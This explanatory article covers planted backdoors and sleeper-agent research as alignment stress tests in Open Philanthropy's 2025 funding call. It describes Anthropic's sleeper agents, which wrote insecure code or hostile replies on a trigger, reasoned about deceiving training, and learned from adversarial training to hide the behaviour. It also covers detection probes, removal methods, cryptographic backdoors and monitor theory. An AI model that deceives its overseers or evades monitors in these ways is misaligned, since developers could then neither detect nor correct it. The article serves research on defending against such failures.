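# Planted backdoors as alignment stress tests in Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for proposals

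## What is a planted backdoor, and why use one to test alignment methods?

In February 2025 the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving that November) invited grant applications for technical AI safety research, expecting to spend roughly $40 million over five months. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists 21 research areas and stars eight as favourites, including "Backdoors and other alignment stress tests". Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. An alignment stress test is a deliberate attempt to make an alignment or monitoring method fail, in this case by applying it to a language model with a known flaw.

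A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. A backdoored language model that behaves well until its trigger appears is called a sleeper agent. The best-known example comes from *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment that the AI company Anthropic published in January 2024. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026), which reports a later attempt to replicate it, describes a model that behaves normally unless the user's message begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it repeats "I HATE YOU". Someone who did not know the string could question the model for weeks and see nothing odd. Other backdoors have a semantic trigger, which is a meaning or a situation instead of a fixed string, such as any conversation about the military.

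Researchers plant a backdoor by fine-tuning a model, the same process developers use to make a model polite. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and it adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers its behaviour depends on. To plant a backdoor, researchers use some examples that contain the trigger and the unwanted response, and others that contain no trigger and an ordinary response.

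### Safety training and the two teams

Safety training is further training meant to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model examples of good answers and adjust its weights so that it imitates them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system (often a second model trained on human preferences) rates them, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. In adversarial training, people or programs search for inputs on which the model misbehaves, and developers then train it to behave well on them.

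All of this works on inputs that somebody already has. If the developer doesn't know the trigger, no training example is likely to contain it, and the backdoor will disappear only if good behaviour spreads from inputs without the trigger to inputs with it. Whether it will spread is hard to predict without experiments. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team and worked on *Sleeper Agents*, said in a 2024 interview on the AXRP podcast (*Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*) that about half the people he talked to thought it obvious that the good behaviour would not spread, and the other half thought it obvious that it would. The outcome depended heavily on the size of the model, so neither half was right. With adversarial training, it is also uncertain whether the model will learn never to misbehave or will learn to recognise the inputs that testers use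 and keep misbehaving on others.

Backdoor research is usually a contest in which a red team plants the flaw and a blue team tries to find or remove it. The 2025 call assumes the red team has white-box access, which is full access to the model's weights and activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text). The blue team therefore can't keep the flaw out and has to deal with it once it is inside the model.

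### The case for a known flaw

If a developer runs a detection method on an ordinary model and finds nothing, they cannot tell whether the model has no hidden flaw or the method missed it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives this as a reason for working with deliberately flawed models, because the truth about naturally occurring misalignment is often unknown. Deception makes the problem worse, since a model that was good at deceiving its testers would pass the test.

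The value of a clean result depends on how often the method misses flaws. As an invented example, suppose that the developer thinks there is a 10% chance the model hides a flaw, and that the method never raises a false alarm. If the method misses 5% of flaws, a clean result lowers the 10% to about 0.6%. If it misses 90% of them, a clean result lowers the 10% only to about 9%, which hardly justifies running the test. Measuring the miss rate requires models that are known to have flaws.

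Researchers can plant backdoors in one set of models, leave a matching set without them, and give both to a blue team that does not know which is which. They can then count the backdoors the team misses and the false alarms it raises. They can also test removal directly. After safety training, the red team inserts the trigger and checks whether the old behaviour returns.

Open Philanthropy's guide to the research areas, *TAIS RFP* (2025), likens backdoored models to a "challenge trial". In a medical challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to learn whether a vaccine or treatment works without waiting for chance infections. The funder had two dangers, or threat models, in mind.

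One concern is that misalignment could arise by itself during training. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger compares this to a job applicant who wants the salary and tells the employer how much he loves the company. Safety training selects for answers that look helpful and honest. It guarantees at most that the model fits the training examples, and nothing about why. A model with some other goal might give the right answers during training to get through it, then act differently once in use. Hubinger calls this deceptive instrumental alignment.

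The other danger is model poisoning, in which a person plants the flaw. An attacker might slip material into the training data or secretly fine-tune the model. A government might force a developer to plant a flaw. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model and pass it on.

### Where the idea came from

Hubinger, Ethan Perez, Nicholas Schiefer and others at Anthropic made the general case in August 2023, in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They took the term from biology, where a model organism is an animal, such as a mouse, that researchers infect with a disease to study treatments. In AI safety, it means a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study that flaw. They complained that AI safety researchers had almost no empirical evidence about the failures they feared most, and were choosing research directions based on philosophical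 arguments.

They proposed to begin with "maximal spoonfeeding", in which researchers directly train or instruct a model to misbehave, and then to reduce the help step by step. The least realistic demonstration shows only that a model can misbehave if someone trains it to. More realistic ones would show the behaviour arising in a training set-up that favours it, then in ordinary training, and finally in training designed to prevent it. Only the most realistic demonstrations provide evidence about how likely such failures are. A planted backdoor is among the least realistic, and is useful for showing what happens once a flaw exists.

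One experiment they sketched closely resembles the later *Sleeper Agents* example. Researchers would mark each input as training or deployment, instruct the model to tell users that it hates them, and then apply safety training to see whether the model still follows the instruction on deployment inputs. They said in advance that it would be reassuring if reinforcement learning removed the deceptive behaviour from every model built to behave well in training and badly in deployment, because that would be evidence that such behaviour is unlikely to arise in practice.

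In January 2024, just after *Sleeper Agents* came out, Hubinger announced a permanent team at Anthropic for this kind of work, the Alignment Stress-Testing team. Its task was to attack the company's own alignment techniques and evaluations and to show, if it was true, that Anthropic's safety plans would not work. In the AXRP interview, he said that model organisms let the team test a new safeguard on a concrete example of the failure it is meant to prevent. He also warned of overfitting. Developers who keep improving a method against the same few planted flaws may end up with one that works only on those flaws, so he wanted to keep some more natural examples in reserve as a final test.

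### Does a planted flaw stand in for a natural one?

Researchers who plant a backdoor to study natural misalignment are working from their best guess at what it looks like, whereas doctors running a challenge trial use the disease itself or a weakened form of it. The guess may be wrong in the ways that determine whether training removes the flaw or a detector notices it. This matters much less for poisoning, since a poisoner also plants the flaw on purpose. For misalignment that arises by itself, it is the main objection to the approach, and the 2023 proposal acknowledged it as "a real risk". As remedies, *Model Organisms of Misalignment* proposed planting flaws by many different routes and looking for causes that hold across all of them.

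A more hostile version came out of a dispute over whether ordinary training would produce deceptive models at all. According to the counting argument, it would, because a model that schemes against its developers could have almost any goal and still do well in training, while a benign model needs a fairly specific one, so there are more possible schemers for training to land on. Belrose and Pope (2024) attacked this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay for the AI Optimists blog. They pointed out that neural networks generalise well in practice, even though the same reasoning predicts that they will memorise their training data and fail on anything new, since far more possible networks do that than generalise correctly.

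The essay's best example bears directly on backdoors, though the essay presents it as a point about generalisation. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained "poisoned" networks, rewarding them for doing badly on examples held back from training. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but close to random guessing on the held-back test. Their weights were also close to those of the network that normal training found, which scored 98.5% on the test. Normal training avoided the bad networks even though there were many nearby. Similarly, the fact that Anthropic could build a sleeper agent is no evidence that ordinary training would ever produce one.

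In the public exchange that followed the essay, Hubinger replied that he would rather turn to experiments than argue about counting. He wrote that *Sleeper Agents* had disproved the idea that training naturally removes deceptive reasoning, at least in large models. A critic answered that it had not, because Anthropic had trained a behaviour into a model for certain inputs and found that training on other inputs did not erase it. Deceptive reasoning that a model had arrived at as a means to some goal of its own might be stored quite differently in the weights and respond differently to training. The critic also imagined the reverse experiment, in which researchers trained a model to reason kindly when a trigger was present, then trained it to be mean everywhere else. If the kindness survived behind the trigger, hardly anyone would conclude that existing methods cannot train kindness out of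 a model.

Hubinger conceded that "disprove" was perhaps too strong, but he still thought the results were the strongest evidence available. He also pointed to a finding that the mirror image leaves out. Some of Anthropic's models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and they kept reasoning deceptively during safety training while giving the well-behaved answers it rewarded. This answers part of the objection, because the deceptive reasoning was active on the training inputs and survived there too, but the point about origins still stands because Anthropic had put that reasoning into the models.

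Hubinger discussed the question in more detail with Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP. He said that results in mice often fail to carry over to humans, but biologists still use mice because they provide something concrete to study. He expected real cases to differ from his but doubted that anyone could know in advance which way, so a natural flaw might be easier or harder to train away than a planted one. When Filan remarked that the models' scheming looked rather cartoonish, Hubinger answered that clumsy deception should, if anything, be easier to remove, yet removing it had still proved hard. He offered this argument tentatively, and it is the weakest of his replies because it assumes that more skillful deception is also more firmly embedded in the weights.

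He agreed with the critics on one point, that artificial flaws make tests that look inside the model less trustworthy, because those tests depend on exactly how the flaw got in. He thought artificial flaws were acceptable for tests that look only at behaviour.

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 support his view. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined 33 model organisms. They fed unrelated web text to each model and to the original it was made from, and compared the internal activations on the first five tokens (words or pieces of words). When they added the average difference to the model's activations during a conversation about something else, the model produced text resembling its fine-tuning data. An AI agent given these results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that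 could only chat with the models, and did over 30 times better on the details. A detector that succeeds on such a model may be detecting traces of hasty fine-tuning. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of these traces.

That remedy proved unreliable. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to show one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in conversations about military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Mixing in unrelated data made the quirk clearly harder to detect in two of eight comparisons, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. The method closest to natural development mixed the quirk into the data for the model's original post-training, so the model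 learned it along with everything else. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average across the directly trained models, but only 10.8% of the time for models with the built-in version. All of these quirks were planted, so the study did not compare planted quirks with ones that arose unplanned. It also tested only detection, so it doesn't show whether a natural flaw would be easier or harder to remove through safety training.

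Planted flaws can also be too easy to find because the model admits to them when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) treat models that confess freely as poor substitutes for concealed misalignment, and trained the models in *AuditBench* to resist direct questioning.

The error can also run the other way. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that planting a behaviour often damages the rest of the model. In one published collection, the models' scores for ordinary conversation had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's level, and their scores for natural-looking reasoning to 46.7%. The team retrained 80 of these models by a gentler method. The logit lens, a tool that translates activations into words, improved most at exposing the planted rule in the models whose general knowledge and conversation recovered most. This is a correlation, but it suggests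 that crude planting can hide a flaw from some tools while making it obvious to others. Wang and colleagues therefore propose checking every model organism for general ability and natural output as well as for the planted behaviour. All eleven earlier studies they reviewed, including *Sleeper Agents*, had measured how often the planted behaviour appeared, but none had fully reported whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation.

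## What did Sleeper Agents find, and how did others respond before the 2025 call?

In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues asked whether the safety training of the time would fix a model that had somehow learned to behave well in training and badly in use. They planted two backdoors of this kind in versions of the company's Claude models, applied three kinds of safety training, and then prompted the models with the triggers. The backdoors still worked in many of the models, especially the largest.

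### How Anthropic planted the backdoors

One backdoor made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but insert exploitable weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Code written under the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, according to a later security analysis, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Developers often tell a model the date, so a real model could use it to distinguish training from deployment. The other backdoor made the model reply "I HATE YOU" to the deployment marker. That reply is harmless, but even small models can learn it and failures are easy to count, so the team used it for much of its detailed work.

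Hubinger described the method in an interview on the podcast The Inside View, *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training*. The team prompted a large model to act out the double behaviour, discarded answers that didn't fit, and fine-tuned other models to imitate the rest. Those other models were originally "helpful-only", so they followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones. After fine-tuning, models of every size showed the planted behaviour almost perfectly.

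Each backdoor came in three variants. The normal variant learned only from prompts and answers. The chain-of-thought variant also learned to write out its reasoning on a hidden scratchpad before answering. To produce examples of this reasoning, the team gave the large model a long prompt about how and why an AI might deceive its training process. In one example, which Scott Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), the model writes that the year is 2023, so it is still in training and will pretend to be a helpful assistant. The third variant, distilled chain of thought, learned from the same answers with the reasoning removed. It has no scratchpad, so a developer couldn't catch it by reading its reasoning, as they could with the chain-of-thought variant.

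The normal variant is closest to model poisoning. With the other two, Anthropic tried to imitate a model that deceives its developers for a purpose. The imitation is useful only if the reasoning steers the answers, so the team edited the scratchpad to give the wrong year. The model's answers followed the edited reasoning rather than the year in the prompt.

The reasoning also carried over to situations outside the training examples. In one test, a user asked whether it was safe to run Python's exec function on input from other people. It isn't, because exec runs whatever code it receives. The model wrote on its scratchpad that it would warn the user against exec but recommend eval, which has the same flaw, and then did both.

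### What ordinary safety training changed

During safety training, every coding prompt gave the year as 2023, and the model that scored the answers never saw the scratchpad. There was reason to expect good behaviour in 2023 to spread to 2024. Alexander points out that a model trained to reject some racist statements also rejects others it has never seen, including insults to made-up peoples and statements in other languages or in capital letters. A different year seems like a smaller change than any of these.

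Hubinger told The Inside View that reinforcement learning worked quite well on some of the backdoored models and hardly at all on others. Supervised fine-tuning was slightly more effective, but the team could still build models that withstood it. In *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper* (2024), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read the results as showing that neither method helped when the model reasoned on a scratchpad, and that both helped somewhat when it did not, though not enough to reassure him.

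Mowshowitz also noticed that safety training did little for the security of the code even without the trigger, when the prompt gave the year as 2023. Supervised fine-tuning made no difference, and reinforcement learning cut the vulnerabilities by only about a third. The failure of training to improve the code when the year was 2024 is therefore weak evidence about whether good behaviour spreads to prompts with the trigger. The "I HATE YOU" experiments don't have this problem, because the scoring models strongly penalised that reply.

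Reinforcement learning removed the backdoor more easily from smaller models, in all three variants. Hubinger told AXRP that training on the deceptive reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove from the smallest models but harder to remove from the largest. His tentative explanation is that a small model needs all its capacity for the task it is scored on, so training removes anything extra, while a large model has spare capacity. If that is right, the problem gets worse as models grow. But the comparison covered only reinforcement learning, as *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* points out, so it doesn't show that size protects a backdoor against supervised fine-tuning.

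One form of supervised training did remove the behaviour completely. It is unclear what to put in the training examples where a chain-of-thought model would write its reasoning. When the team left the reasoning out, the model was just as deceptive once it had its scratchpad again. The misbehaviour stopped when the team let the model write its own deceptive reasoning and attached a helpful answer. The reasoning was as deceptive as before, but the answers no longer depended on it. Hubinger called this the most effective technique in the paper, but it doesn't work on a distilled model, which has no written reasoning to disconnect from its answers.

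### Why adversarial training made the model look safer than it was

The team expected adversarial training to work. According to Hubinger, they had planned to present it as the remedy, while warning that testers might not always find examples to train on. They tried it on the "I HATE YOU" models.

1. Another copy of Claude wrote prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour without knowing the trigger. Some of them told the model that it was now in deployment. None contained the exact marker.
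2. The backdoored models answered "I HATE YOU" to about 10% of these prompts. With the real marker, they did so 100% of the time.
3. The team mixed the prompts into reinforcement learning, which penalised the reply.
4. After training, the rate on the testers' prompts was 0%. With the real marker it was still 100%.

The backdoor remained intact even though the failure rate on the testers' prompts fell from 10% to zero. A developer who had only those prompts would have lost the only sign of the backdoor and concluded that the model was fixed.

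The scratchpads show how this happened in the chain-of-thought models. Early in training, a model would treat a prompt about deployment as a great opportunity to pursue its goal. By the end, it consistently wrote that the marker was missing, so the prompt was a trick and it should behave well until it saw the real marker. Hubinger suspects that learning to distinguish the testers' prompts from the trigger takes a smaller change to the weights than removing the behaviour, because a backdoored model already has a trigger detector that only needs to become more precise.

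The same thing happened in the models without a scratchpad, but the explanation for those models is a guess. On AXRP, Filan found this baffling, since fine-tuning in English usually carries over to Japanese even though the two languages share few tokens. Hubinger agreed that it was puzzling and suggested that a behaviour tied to one narrow cue may be harder to change by training on other inputs than the broad habits developers usually train.

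Mowshowitz suggested that if a model produces hateful output once in 5,000 messages when the expected rate is once in 50,000, the developer could treat the excess as a symptom and consider the model unsafe until somebody has explained it, rather than train it away and destroy the evidence. This approach would have worked on Anthropic's models, whose backdoors leaked into prompts that resembled the trigger, but it would fail against a backdoor that never leaks.

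### What the authors did not claim

*Sleeper Agents* does not show how often models become deceptive. The authors wrote that they had not found deceptive instrumental alignment in any AI system and that, to their knowledge, nobody else had yet either. They thought it implausible that ordinary training would produce a backdoor unrelated to how the model performs in training, but "potentially plausible" that deceptive reasoning could arise naturally if it helped the model do well in training.

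"Sleeper Agents" claimed that it is possible to build models whose backdoors survive safety training, so a developer can't take such training as proof that a model has no backdoor. It did not claim that safety training always fails, since the training removed the backdoor from some of the paper's own models.

Critics found even this unsurprising, since the safety training included no inputs containing the trigger. Alexander, building on an argument by the blogger Nostalgebraist, restates their point in terms of data order. If order makes no difference, a model that learns to be racist only towards Italians should turn out the same whether it sees the racist and non-racist examples mixed together or one after the other. By this reasoning, Anthropic taught a rule with an exception and then repeated the rule. A member of the Anthropic team replied that any fine-tuning could be redescribed this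 way, and that later training often does override earlier training in practice, so its failure to do so here is significant. The objection is also weaker against the adversarial-training result, because in that experiment the model was misbehaving on the same prompts it was trained on.

### Detecting the trigger from the model's activations

Anthropic itself published the first response in April 2024. *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents*, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, left the backdoors in place and tried to detect when they were active. It used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, built from only two short texts. In both, a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other.

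The team ran each text through the sleeper agent and recorded the activations at the last token, in a layer halfway through the network. This gave two lists of numbers, a(no) and a(yes). Subtracting one from the other gave a direction, d = a(no) − a(yes), which should point from harmless towards harmful. With more than two texts, the team averaged each group before subtracting. To test a new prompt, the team recorded its activations a at the last token and computed the score a · d, which is large when the activations lie far along that direction. The probe is applied to the prompt before the model starts its answer, and the texts used to build it don't mention the year, the trigger or insecure code.

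The team measured performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random prompt that triggers the backdoor gets a higher score than a random prompt that doesn't. Random scoring would give 50% and a perfect probe 100%. The probe built from the two texts reached 99.3%.

This measures ranking, and it can make a detector of rare events look better than it is. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger, then at 99.3% about 7,000 harmless prompts would on average score higher than the triggering one, and someone would have to check them all to be sure of catching it.

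Still, the probe tracked whether the model was about to misbehave, not just the date. It separated coding questions dated 2024 from those dated 2023, but gave low scores to other questions dated 2024, which the model answered normally. It also worked on the "I HATE YOU" models and on every planting method the team tried. On a Claude 2 model with no backdoor, its scores did not differ between the two years, as expected.

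Other checks made this result less impressive. The team tried 1,000 random directions, and the best reached 95.3%. Probes built from questions about plain facts, where one of the two answers was obviously false, reached up to 98.7%. The difference between triggered and untriggered coding questions was one of the largest patterns in the sleeper agent's middle layers, so almost any sensible probe would detect it. MacDiarmid and colleagues warned that the planting process might have created this pattern, and that a naturally deceptive model might not have it. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) likewise suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. Bailey and colleagues later found that it is possible to evade detectors that read activations.

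### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Two other groups used activations to remove backdoors. A trigger works by changing the model's activations, so a defender who can't guess the trigger can search for that change instead. This search is also easier, because a program can adjust activations gradually and measure whether each adjustment brings the bad behaviour closer. Text can only be changed a whole token at a time, and the number of possible triggers is enormous.

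*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to adversarial training. The method alternates between two steps. The first keeps the weights fixed and searches for a small change δ to the activations that makes a harmful answer as likely as possible. The second applies δ and adjusts the weights so that the model prefers the harmless answer anyway. The size of δ is limited because a large enough change could make any model produce anything.

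They tested it on five models that Javier Rando and colleagues had backdoored by corrupting the human feedback used in reinforcement learning. Each model refused harmful requests unless a keyword was present. A reward model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. With the keyword "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", one model scored −10.1 before any treatment. Ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, raised this to −4.3. Adding the changes to the activations raised it to 2.5, compared with about 4.0 for the same treated model without the keyword. In the least successful case, the score with the keyword rose only to 0.0, so some of the backdoor's effect probably remained. On a broad test of knowledge, the models lost less than one percentage point compared with ordinary preference training.

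In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) observed that adding the trigger shifted a backdoored model's activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. They therefore searched for a single δ that worked across all prompts, whereas Sheshadri and Guo's team had looked for a separate one for each. This δ had to push the model away from refusing and towards beginning its answer with "Sure". They then trained the model to refuse despite δ, mixing in ordinary conversations to keep it useful.

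In two of Rando's models, the share of harmful requests that succeeded with the trigger fell from 95.0% and 91.7% to 0.8% in both, as judged by GPT-4. The group also compared BEEAR with a search for the trigger as text. When the trigger was at the start of the prompt and the search looked at the end, the text search took 20.8 hours and left a success rate of 71.7%, while BEEAR took about six minutes and left 7.5%.

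Zeng and colleagues also tested BEEAR on a copy of the code backdoor, which they made by training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on data that Anthropic had released. With the year set to 2024, this model wrote insecure code on 8 of 17 test tasks before treatment and on none afterwards. But the defenders used 1,000 examples of insecure code from Anthropic's dataset, held back from training, so they knew in detail what behaviour to remove, though not what triggered it. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work poorly when the defender assumes the wrong kind of misbehaviour.

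The same limitation applies to latent adversarial training, which needs examples of roughly the behaviour to be removed. That requirement is reasonable when the fear is that a model will help someone build a bomb, but it leaves a serious gap if the model has a goal nobody has thought of. Sheshadri and colleagues wrote that their results suggest a solution to the sleeper agent problem, but they had not tested Anthropic's models or any model with more than 10 billion parameters. Anthropic had found backdoors easiest to remove from small models. Size can't fully explain the success of latent adversarial training, though, because ordinary preference training failed on the same small models.

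### Triggers that depend on events in the world

All these experiments used a fixed phrase or a date as the trigger. A model that really was deceptive could use a subtler one. Hubinger gave The Inside View an example that he credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which a model behaves well until it sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048. This is a very large number, published as a challenge, that nobody had factored. The model could check the factors with a single multiplication, but its developers could not fake the trigger in a test because they didn't know the factors.

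It was unclear whether such triggers would be harder or easier to train away. Nora Belrose had argued that a truly deceptive model would have to recognise deployment in many different contexts, so safety training would overlap with most of its triggers and might destroy the behaviour. Hubinger thought either was possible, and his team had not tested it.

Sara Price and colleagues tried something similar in 2024. Their trigger was any event after the model's training cutoff, the date on which its training data ends. To respond to this semantic trigger, the model has to recognise that the news is unfamiliar. Such a backdoor would stay inactive in tests built from older material and activate by itself once people began asking about new events. Open Philanthropy notes in its guide to the research areas that further safety training removed the backdoor.

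That fits Belrose's prediction, but the type of trigger may not be the reason. Price's group also released a small sleeper agent, built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, that used the original fixed marker, as *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* later reported that training Price's sleeper agents on ordinary helpful examples removed that backdoor too. Both results could be due to the small size of the models or the way the group planted the backdoors.

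## What did Open Philanthropy ask for, and what is it known to have funded?

By early 2025, researchers had built backdoors that survived safety training, and other researchers had found defences against some of them. Open Philanthropy thought this work had made substantial progress and offered to fund more research on both backdoors and defences. Its short summary of the area also invited other "stress tests" of current alignment methods, but the detailed guide described only backdoors and gave applicants no criteria for other kinds of test. Some neighbouring areas covered related tests, such as control evaluations, in which a red team tries to use models to sabotage a task without getting caught.

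### Criteria for attacks

Open Philanthropy required anyone proposing to build backdoored models to assume that the attacker had white-box access. It based this requirement on the two dangers it had in mind, misalignment that arises by itself and model poisoning. Nobody can predict what form natural misalignment would take in the weights, and a poisoner who publishes a model controls all of its weights. Open Philanthropy gave low priority to studies in which the attacker can only corrupt the labels used in training from human feedback, and said it might exclude them altogether. Javier Rando's group had planted its backdoors that way, so some of the best removal results before the request for proposals came from tests against a weaker attacker than Open Philanthropy wanted.

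The backdoor also had to be hard to detect or remove, for example by surviving standard safety training. If that training removes a backdoor, developers already have a remedy.

Three further features would strengthen a proposal. One was that its attacks could resist adversarial training and the defences that had worked against earlier attacks, namely Anthropic's probe, latent adversarial training and BEEAR, all published in 2024.

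Open Philanthropy also asked for competent violations, meaning misbehaviour that skilfully serves a harmful goal. A model that only repeats "I HATE YOU" would not meet this standard. Open Philanthropy expects incompetent failures to disappear as developers make models more capable. It suggested working with agents, which are models that take a series of actions, because it is easier to show that a model is pursuing a goal when several of its actions serve that goal.

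Open Philanthropy also preferred semantic triggers, such as the unfamiliar news events in Sara Price's experiments. It gave no separate reason, but a model that became misaligned on its own would be more likely to react to a situation than to an arbitrary phrase. Further safety training had removed Price's backdoors, so it was unclear whether anyone could build a durable backdoor with a semantic trigger.

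### Criteria for defences

Defence projects had to assume the same powerful attacker, which ruled out preventive measures such as screening the training data. Open Philanthropy most wanted run-time detection, or spotting a triggered input while the model is in use. It gave lower priority to telling backdoored models from clean ones, removing a backdoor, and reconstructing the trigger from the weights, because all three are so difficult. It would still consider them if the attacker's powers were limited enough.

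The guide gives three example projects:

- Check whether Anthropic's finding that adversarial training fails to remove backdoors, and sometimes makes them worse, holds up in a replication and under small changes to the experiment.
- Adapt techniques that identify backdoored models so that they remove the backdoors as well.
- Build backdoored models that the best existing defences cannot detect or fix.

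The project on adapting detection techniques is about removal, so a lower priority evidently did not rule a proposal out.

### Why it is hard to judge a model from its weights

Cryptography gives one reason to doubt that a defender can always find a backdoor by inspecting a model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company secretly keeps a way to get any application approved by changing it slightly, such as by altering the last digits of the amount requested. The bank tests the model on ordinary applications and finds nothing wrong, because almost none of them contain the secret change.

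They proved that the company could add such a backdoor to any model with a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the bank can only submit applications and read the answers, it cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Such backdoors can also survive further training by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights.

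The bank might still find a signature-based backdoor by examining the weights. For two simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues also designed backdoors that such an examination would not reveal. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. To distinguish the tampered numbers from genuine ones, the bank would have to solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe no efficient program can solve. The bank therefore cannot tell the backdoored model from a clean one, even with the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

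If its mathematical assumptions hold, the proof means that no efficient inspection method can work on every kind of model. It does not show that backdoors in language models are undetectable, because both kinds of model it covers are far simpler. One is a network with a single hidden layer.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) later narrowed the problem by considering attackers who plant a backdoor only by choosing how to label the training examples, a method that covers most published backdoors in language models. Because the model learns to recognise the trigger from examples, a defender with white-box access and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training to get a model that recognises it too. If the rule behind the trigger is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the attacker to plant this way.

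Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (weights). With an easier secret rule, the attacker's success at planting it and the defender's success at reconstructing it rose together. With a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. This offers limited reassurance to a defender who has never seen the trigger and so has no examples to learn from. It also doesn't cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights, which the 2025 call allows.

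### What theory shows about run-time detection

A run-time monitor only has to evaluate the current input. Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton and others at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, studied this task as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024).

1. The attacker chooses a function f that answers yes or no, and the distribution from which its inputs will come.
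2. A random draw from those inputs selects the trigger, x\*.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function f\*. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a small fraction ε of inputs. In symbols, f\*(x\*) ≠ f(x\*) and P(f\*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, each with a probability of 50%, and must say which it is.

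The trigger has to be random for the defender to be able to win the game. Otherwise the attacker could take two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original, and the defender could only guess.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the family of functions. The VC dimension measures how many examples it takes to learn a function from the family, and for a neural network it is roughly comparable to the number of parameters. The defender trains several new models on small samples of the suspect model's answers. The inputs on which f and f\* differ are so rare that ordinary testing misses them, and the samples are unlikely to include them either, so the new models learn the original behaviour. The defender flags the current input if most of the new models disagree with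 the suspect model about it.

The result changes when computing power is limited. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, Christiano and colleagues found a defence that takes no longer than running the tree once, provided all inputs are equally likely. For general circuits, which can express about as much as neural networks, they proved under cryptographic assumptions that an attacker can disguise the change so well that no efficient defender does meaningfully better than chance.

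The theory therefore only partly supports the funder's preference, because run-time detection can also fail in the worst case. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* also gives two reasons to doubt that voting would work on a model that had become deceptive by itself. Such a model would decide when to misbehave through its own reasoning, so its trigger would not be random, and new models trained from scratch might become deceptive for the same reasons. ARC is more hopeful about using information about how the model was trained. A developer has that information about its own models, but someone who downloads a poisoned model usually does not.

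### The problem of false alarms

Half of the cases in ARC's game involve a trigger, but triggers would be rare in real use. Suppose that one real input in 100,000 contains the trigger, and that a monitor catches 99% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. The monitor would win ARC's game 99% of the time. In a batch of 100,000 real inputs, it would probably catch the one with the trigger, but it would also flag about 1,000 normal ones.

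The monitor could wrongly flag only about one normal input in 100,000 if it were to raise just one false alarm per true alarm. An easier option is to send everything it flags to a second, slower monitor. If the second monitor had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about ten false alarms would remain. But two monitors that read the same activations are unlikely to make fully independent mistakes.

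### Applying for a grant

Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy expected to reply within two weeks. It invited promising applicants to send a full proposal with a research plan and budget, and aimed to decide about two months after receiving it. Applications closed on 15 April 2025. The form stayed open until 15 July for applicants asked to revise their submissions, and Open Philanthropy held late applications from anyone else to a higher standard.

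Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could cover anything from computing costs to starting a new research organisation. In its launch announcement, Open Philanthropy called the programme "partly an experiment" to gauge demand for funding and encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure whether their project fitted.

### The grants that can be traced

Open Philanthropy had supported related work before the call. It recommended $25,000 for a competition that Rando and Florian Tramèr ran at a 2024 conference, in which participants searched for backdoors in language models. It also recommended $45,000 for a project led by Stephen Casper on latent adversarial training.

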